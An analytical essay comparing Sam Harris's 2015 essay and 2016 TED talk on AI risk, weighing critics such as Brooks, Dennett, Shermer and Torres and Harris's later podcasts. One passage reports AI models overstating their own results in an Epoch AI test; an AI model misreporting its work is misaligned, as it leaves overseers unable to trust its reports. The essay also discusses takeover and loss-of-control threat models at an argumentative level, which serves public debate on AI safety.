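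Norvig worried most that machines would displace workers within years, rather than over generations as in earlier revolutions, and that this would raise unemployment and inequality. Harris held fairly similar views on this subject.

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2015) argued that people were fooled by impressive results. He pointed out that chess programs beat every human player but can't explain why one move is better than another, except that it leaves the opponent with worse options. A program of the time could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, but it might also have labeled a grotesque collage of baby parts "baby", and it couldn't have told a robot where to hold the bottle. A person who can label the photograph can also tell a baby from the collage and knows where to hold the bottle, so people assume that the machine does too.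 Brooks concluded that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded".

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the same mistake was the danger. In *The Singularity*, Dennett (2015) feared "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". He argued that each step in ceding this authority makes sense when people take it. If a machine diagnoses illnesses better than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a lawsuit. But people always credit machines with more understanding than they have, and they lose their own skills when they stop practising. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had much the same worry in their joint answer.

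Dennett also called the machine takeover an urban legend. Häggström complained that Dennett mocks the idea for a paragraph and then changes the subject, without giving any argument that an intelligence explosion won't happen. The criticism is fair, because people could hand too much authority to stupid machines this decade and still lose control of clever ones in the next.

As of 2026, machines are no longer clueless about mathematics. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote correct proofs for five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. This is competence by Brooks's own standard, because a proof explains why something is true, whereas a chess program can't explain why its move is good.

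AI has also found the kind of shortcut that Dietterich's second step requires. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49.

Research that depends on experiments has gone less well. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. Even models that fall short on this test may speed up research, because an assistant can save researchers a great deal of time without matching their best ideas.

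Models also still get some easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question, their average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which supports Brooks's choice of a photograph of a baby as his example.

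Dennett's warning has held up better than his mockery. People who have watched a model solve Olympiad problems will naturally trust it to read a chart, and a single try will usually seem to confirm that trust. Both models in Epoch AI's test wrote reports that overstated their results, so a model's own report won't always correct the impression.

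## What the 2016 TED talk kept, dropped and added

Harris returned to his argument in a TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, at the TEDSummit conference in June 2016. TED released the video, which lasts about fourteen minutes, that autumn, and Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, summarized it for the Future of Life Institute on 7 October. The talk has more than six million views, according to TED's Japanese page for it, and far more people have probably come across the argument through the talk than through the essay.

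Much of the essay survives, some of it almost word for word. These are the main passages that Harris kept, dropped and added, with the essay's wording from Edge:

| Passage | Essay, 2015 | Talk, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | | |
| A Stanford or MIT team, run for a week | "20,000 years of human-level intellectual work" | The same words, then "week after week after week" |
| The obedient machine | "the perfect labor-saving device" | The same words, now "powered by sunlight" |
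| Its owners | "a few of us would enjoy unimaginable wealth" | "a few trillionaires" on magazine covers |
| Everyone else | "free to starve" | "free to starve" |
| Russian and Chinese rivals | "Mere rumors" might make us "go berserk" | "mere rumors" could make us "go berserk" |
| Closing image | "building a God" | "building some sort of god" |
| **Dropped** | | |
| Moral philosophy | "whose values should count?" | – |
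| The switch | "ten young men in a room" | – |
| Synthetic biology | Its worst dangers "are not the most tempting" | – |
| **Added** | | |
| Failure to feel alarm | – | "Famine isn't fun" |
| Two doors | – | Stop improving machines, or carry on |
| Three assumptions | – | "there are only three of them" |
| Ants | – | "we annihilate them without a qualm" |
| Range of intelligence | – | John von Neumann, "you and me", a chicken |
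| Alien message | – | "we will arrive on your planet in 50 years" |
| Brain implants | – | Settle safety "before you stick it inside your head" |
| Proposal | – | "something like a Manhattan Project" |

Harris also changed the order. In the essay he begins with an obedient AGI and then says that we can't count on obedience, while in the talk he begins with loss of control and raises the obedient machine later as a further worry. He also opens the talk with a stronger claim. In the essay he calls chaos "a probable outcome", but in the talk he says he can hardly imagine how progress in AI could fail to destroy us or make us destroy each other.

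Harris spends the first minute and a half of the talk on why the danger from AI doesn't frighten people. He says nobody would find it interesting to be convinced that their grandchildren would probably starve, but "death by science fiction" is fun to think about. He admits that he can't summon the right feeling either. This lack of fear may well explain why people who accept the warning do so little about it. But it isn't evidence that the warning is true, since a listener who finds the argument weak will be just as calm as one who is enjoying the story.

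### Two doors and three assumptions

Harris then asks the audience to imagine two doors. Behind one, people stop improving computers for good, which he thinks would take something like a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or, he jokes, Justin Bieber becoming president. Behind the other, people keep improving them until the machines are smarter than people and begin to improve themselves. He calls this an "intelligence explosion", I. J. Good's phrase, which he had not used in the essay.

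The doors leave out the possibility of deliberately stopping short. Governments could limit the most powerful AI systems while other computers went on improving, much as many countries ban human cloning without banning genetics. The limits might fail, but they wouldn't require the end of civilization. The essay addressed this possibility by contrasting AI with synthetic biology and explaining why restraint would be harder in AI. The talk drops that argument, and Harris just tells the audience that the train has left the station and "there's no brake to pull".

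Anyone who still doubts that superintelligent AI is possible, or that it is inevitable, must reject one of three assumptions, he says:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
3. People are probably nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence.

This part of Harris's argument is clearer in the talk than in the essay, where he moved from brains to digital computers without saying that information processing was what mattered. He states that premise in the talk, so an opponent can see which claim to dispute.

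The second assumption is weaker than he needs, however. Harris says that "any progress is enough", however slow, but progress can continue forever without getting anywhere in particular. Suppose that people score 100 on some scale of ability and machines score 50. If machines gain 20 points in the first year, and half as much in each year as in the year before, their total gain is

20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 40

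They would improve every year and never get past 90. Recent AI progress has looked nothing like this, so the example weakens the talk's logic more than its forecast.

Harris calls the third assumption "the crucial insight". He illustrates it with a scale of intelligence that has the mathematician John von Neumann near one end, then ordinary people, then a chicken. The scale shows only how far intelligence can fall below von Neumann's, though it makes it easy to imagine a mind as far beyond him as he was beyond a chicken. Matthew Graves gave a better reason for the assumption the following year in Skeptic's *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence*. The human head had to fit through the birth canal and the brain had to run on few calories, but engineers face neither limit.

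### What the ants add

Someone could accept all three assumptions and still expect superintelligence to be harmless, because none of them concerns the machines' goals. Harris addresses this gap with an analogy to ants. People don't hate ants, and sometimes step over them, but they destroy them without a thought to put up a building. He fears machines that would treat us with "similar disregard", whether or not they were conscious.

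The talk's ant analogy shows how a machine could be dangerous without being malicious. In the essay, Harris was vaguer about this, asking whether a machine would "remain content" to take orders. But he also asked there what a superintelligence might do to secure its survival or its computing resources, and he cut that question from the talk. As a result, the talk never explains why a machine's goals would bring it into conflict with people. The builders in the analogy want the land the ants are on, but Harris doesn't say what people have that a machine would want.

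Unlike ants with humans, people design AI and have a chance, at least at first, to test it or switch it off. The control problem is whether they can use that chance well. Ants have also survived us in enormous numbers, so the ant analogy is better evidence for local disasters than for extinction.

Harris goes furthest beyond the ant analogy when he says that "the slightest divergence" between a machine's goals and ours could destroy us. Our goals are nothing like an ant's, so we can infer little from how we treat ants about how a machine with goals close to ours would treat us.

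### A million times faster

In the essay, Harris asks readers to imagine a machine that thinks a million times faster than its makers. In the talk, he adds a reason to expect that speed, saying that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones.

That doesn't follow. How long a thought takes depends on how many steps it needs as well as on how long each step takes. The brain does a vast number of things at once, and a computer that had to do some of them one after another would lose part of its advantage. If it needed *k* times as many steps in sequence as a brain, and each step were a million times faster, it would think

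1,000,000 ÷ *k*

times as fast. With *k* = 1,000, a week's running would yield about 19 years of work, not 20,000. That would still be an astonishing machine, but nobody can get the right value of *k* from the speed of a circuit.

The figure is older than either text. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that the laws of physics allow for a brain a million times faster than ours, and that a mind sped up this much would live through a year every 31 seconds. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* quotes the passage. Yudkowsky's claim is safer than Harris's because it describes what would happen if someone built such a brain.

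Harris also applies the figure to the race between countries. He says that being six months ahead means being 500,000 years ahead "at a minimum", which is half a year multiplied by a million. That is closer to a maximum, because it assumes that the leader's machine runs at full speed for the whole six months, that the rivals have nothing comparable, and that half a million years of thinking amounts to half a million years of progress.

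### Fifty years and a Manhattan Project

The essay doesn't respond to people who think AGI is far away, but Harris answers them at length in the talk. He quotes an unnamed researcher who compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The researcher was Andrew Ng, then a vice president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Harris calls the appeal to distant dates "a total non sequitur", because "we have no idea how long it will take us" to create the conditions for building superintelligence safely.

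This is the best new argument in the talk. If superintelligence is *T* years away and making it safe takes *S* years, the work has to start within *T* − *S* years. With *T* = 50 and *S* = 60, people are already ten years late, and with *S* = 10 they could wait forty years. Nobody can tell which of these is true from *T* alone.

It still isn't a *total* non sequitur, since for any given *S* a later date leaves more time. Waiting also has some advantages. In *Skeptic*, Graves made much the same case for starting early, but conceded that early researchers know less about what AGI will look like, so their work is less well informed. Harris doesn't address this and moves on to Stuart Russell's message from aliens, which Yudkowsky had used in his Edge answer.

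Harris also responds to the hope that machines will share our values because people will connect them to their brains. He jokes that people normally make sure a technology is safe before putting it inside their heads. His serious objection is that superintelligence alone is probably easier to build than superintelligence plus a complete neuroscience, and competitors in a race will do whatever is easier first. That reasoning applies to any safety measure that takes extra time, so it partly makes up for the talk's omission of synthetic biology.

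Harris says he has no solution, but he now proposes "something like a Manhattan Project" to work out how to avoid an arms race and how to build AI "aligned with our interests". The name is unfortunate, because the original project was a secret effort to build a weapon before an enemy did. He also drops the essay's question about whose values should count, and doesn't ask who "our" refers to or whether a single company should be able to decide for everyone.

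On 28 September 2016, Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and others announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit to support good practice in the field. York University published a commentary on whether this was the answer Harris had hoped for. It almost certainly was not, because he expected companies to see themselves as racing one another, and the partnership left them in charge of their own machines.

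### Shermer and Torres

The following year Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of the magazine Skeptic, wrote two articles against alarm about AI: the column in Scientific American and a longer piece for Skeptic, *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*. Neither seems to be a reply to the talk, since the column never names Harris and the longer article opens with Russell, Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom as the people to answer. Shermer had already made one of his main objections, that artificial minds are a poor match for natural ones, in his answer to the 2015 Edge question, according to Unearned Wisdom's summary, *Michael Shermer (What to think about machines that think)*.

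The column nevertheless covers much of the same ground, and Shermer quotes with approval the remark about Mars that Harris had mocked. He gives four reasons for doubt:

- Disaster requires a long chain of events, and breaking any link would prevent it.
- AI has developed slowly, which leaves time to build in checks.
- Fears of AI project human psychology onto machines, as Pinker had argued on Edge.
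- A machine that wanted something would need emotions, and people could then punish it for behaving badly.

For the chain of conditions, Shermer quotes the robotics professor Alan Winfield, who lists five, from building human-level AI to failing to pull the plug. We can conclude very little from the number of conditions without their probabilities. If each had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 3%. At 90% each, it would be 59%. In the same issue of Skeptic, Graves added that there are many routes to AGI, so the failure of one needn't prevent it. This is a good reply to doubts about whether people will build an AGI, but a weaker one on whether they could turn it off.

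In October 2017 the philosopher Émile Torres replied to the Skeptic article with *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Torres (2017) used the same analogy as Harris, with bulldozers clearing ant colonies to build suburbs. Torres also argued that a machine doesn't need emotions to do harm. A bulldozer with its throttle jammed open can wreck a city, and a heat-seeking missile can find its target, without feeling anything.

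Harris had asserted without argument that a small error in a machine's values could be fatal. Torres tried to defend the idea with an analogy to phone numbers. If you dial nine of the ten digits correctly, you don't reach someone who is 90% similar to the person you wanted. But a soup with nine of its ten ingredients is usually still soup. The analogy can't settle whether human values are more like the number or the soup, which is the point in dispute.

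Torres pointed out that AIs can design better AIs, while cars can't design better cars, so the steady progress of other technologies is a poor guide to how fast AI might improve. This shows that a runaway process is possible but not that it is likely, and Torres admitted that nobody really knew how probable it was. Torres objected mainly to Shermer's confidence, and accepted that superintelligence might turn out to be an over-hyped risk.

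Shermer hadn't changed his mind by 2023, when he gave seven reasons for doubt in Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*. They included the argument about emotions and the claim that there is "time enough to see it coming". He also added a newer argument from Pinker, that it makes little sense to imagine people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it.

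### Harris in 2025 and 2026

By then, Harris was surprised at how little caution AI companies were showing. On 16 September 2025 he released *Can We Survive AI?* (Harris, 2025), a podcast conversation with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, about their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, Harris said Yudkowsky had been among the first people to make him worry about AI. He had credited Musk in 2015, though both may have played a part.

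Harris recalled the old thought experiments in which a laboratory keeps its AI sealed off from the internet and has to decide whether to let it out. He had expected such a "moment of decision", but it wasn't happening. He said that millions of people were using each model as soon as it was useful, though he allowed that companies might be keeping their most powerful models locked up. So the young men at the switch, whom he had cut from the talk, were a poor prediction as well as a caricature. Yudkowsky replied that he had assumed in his arguments that companies would be careful because nobody could have proved in advance that they would be careless.

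The conversation also included an example of instrumental subgoals, which Harris never explained in the essay or the talk. A robot sent to fetch coffee will avoid stepping in front of a bus, because it can't fetch coffee if it's wrecked.

On 10 April 2026 Sam Harris released another conversation, *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (Harris, 2026), with Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. Sam Harris still held most of the views in the talk. They discussed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who became alarmed late in his career, apparently because progress had suddenly sped up. Sam Harris said this reason had "always been a non sequitur", since the danger should have been clear whatever the date. This is hard on Hinton, because if safety takes a fixed number of years, learning that fewer remain is a good reason to worry more.

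Harris still worried about both economic upheaval and loss of control, and said he could not explain why some people worried about neither. He expected even a perfectly aligned AI to eliminate most jobs permanently. People might still want human actors, musicians and basketball players, but he put such work at about 1% of employment.

Sam Harris again used the millionfold speed-up, but he had gone back to assuming it instead of deriving it from circuits. He asked Tristan Harris to imagine having two weeks to think about each reply, which at that speed would take about 1.2 seconds of ordinary time. He also reduced the lead needed to "win the world" from six months to perhaps two months, if the leap to superintelligence was sudden.

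His hopes had changed more than his fears. In 2016 he wanted a great research project, but now he said that an accident on the scale of Chernobyl "might be the best-case scenario", because it could frighten China and the United States into working together. This is hard to reconcile with his warning in the talk that we have "only one chance" to set up a self-improving superintelligence correctly, unless a weaker system causes the accident first.
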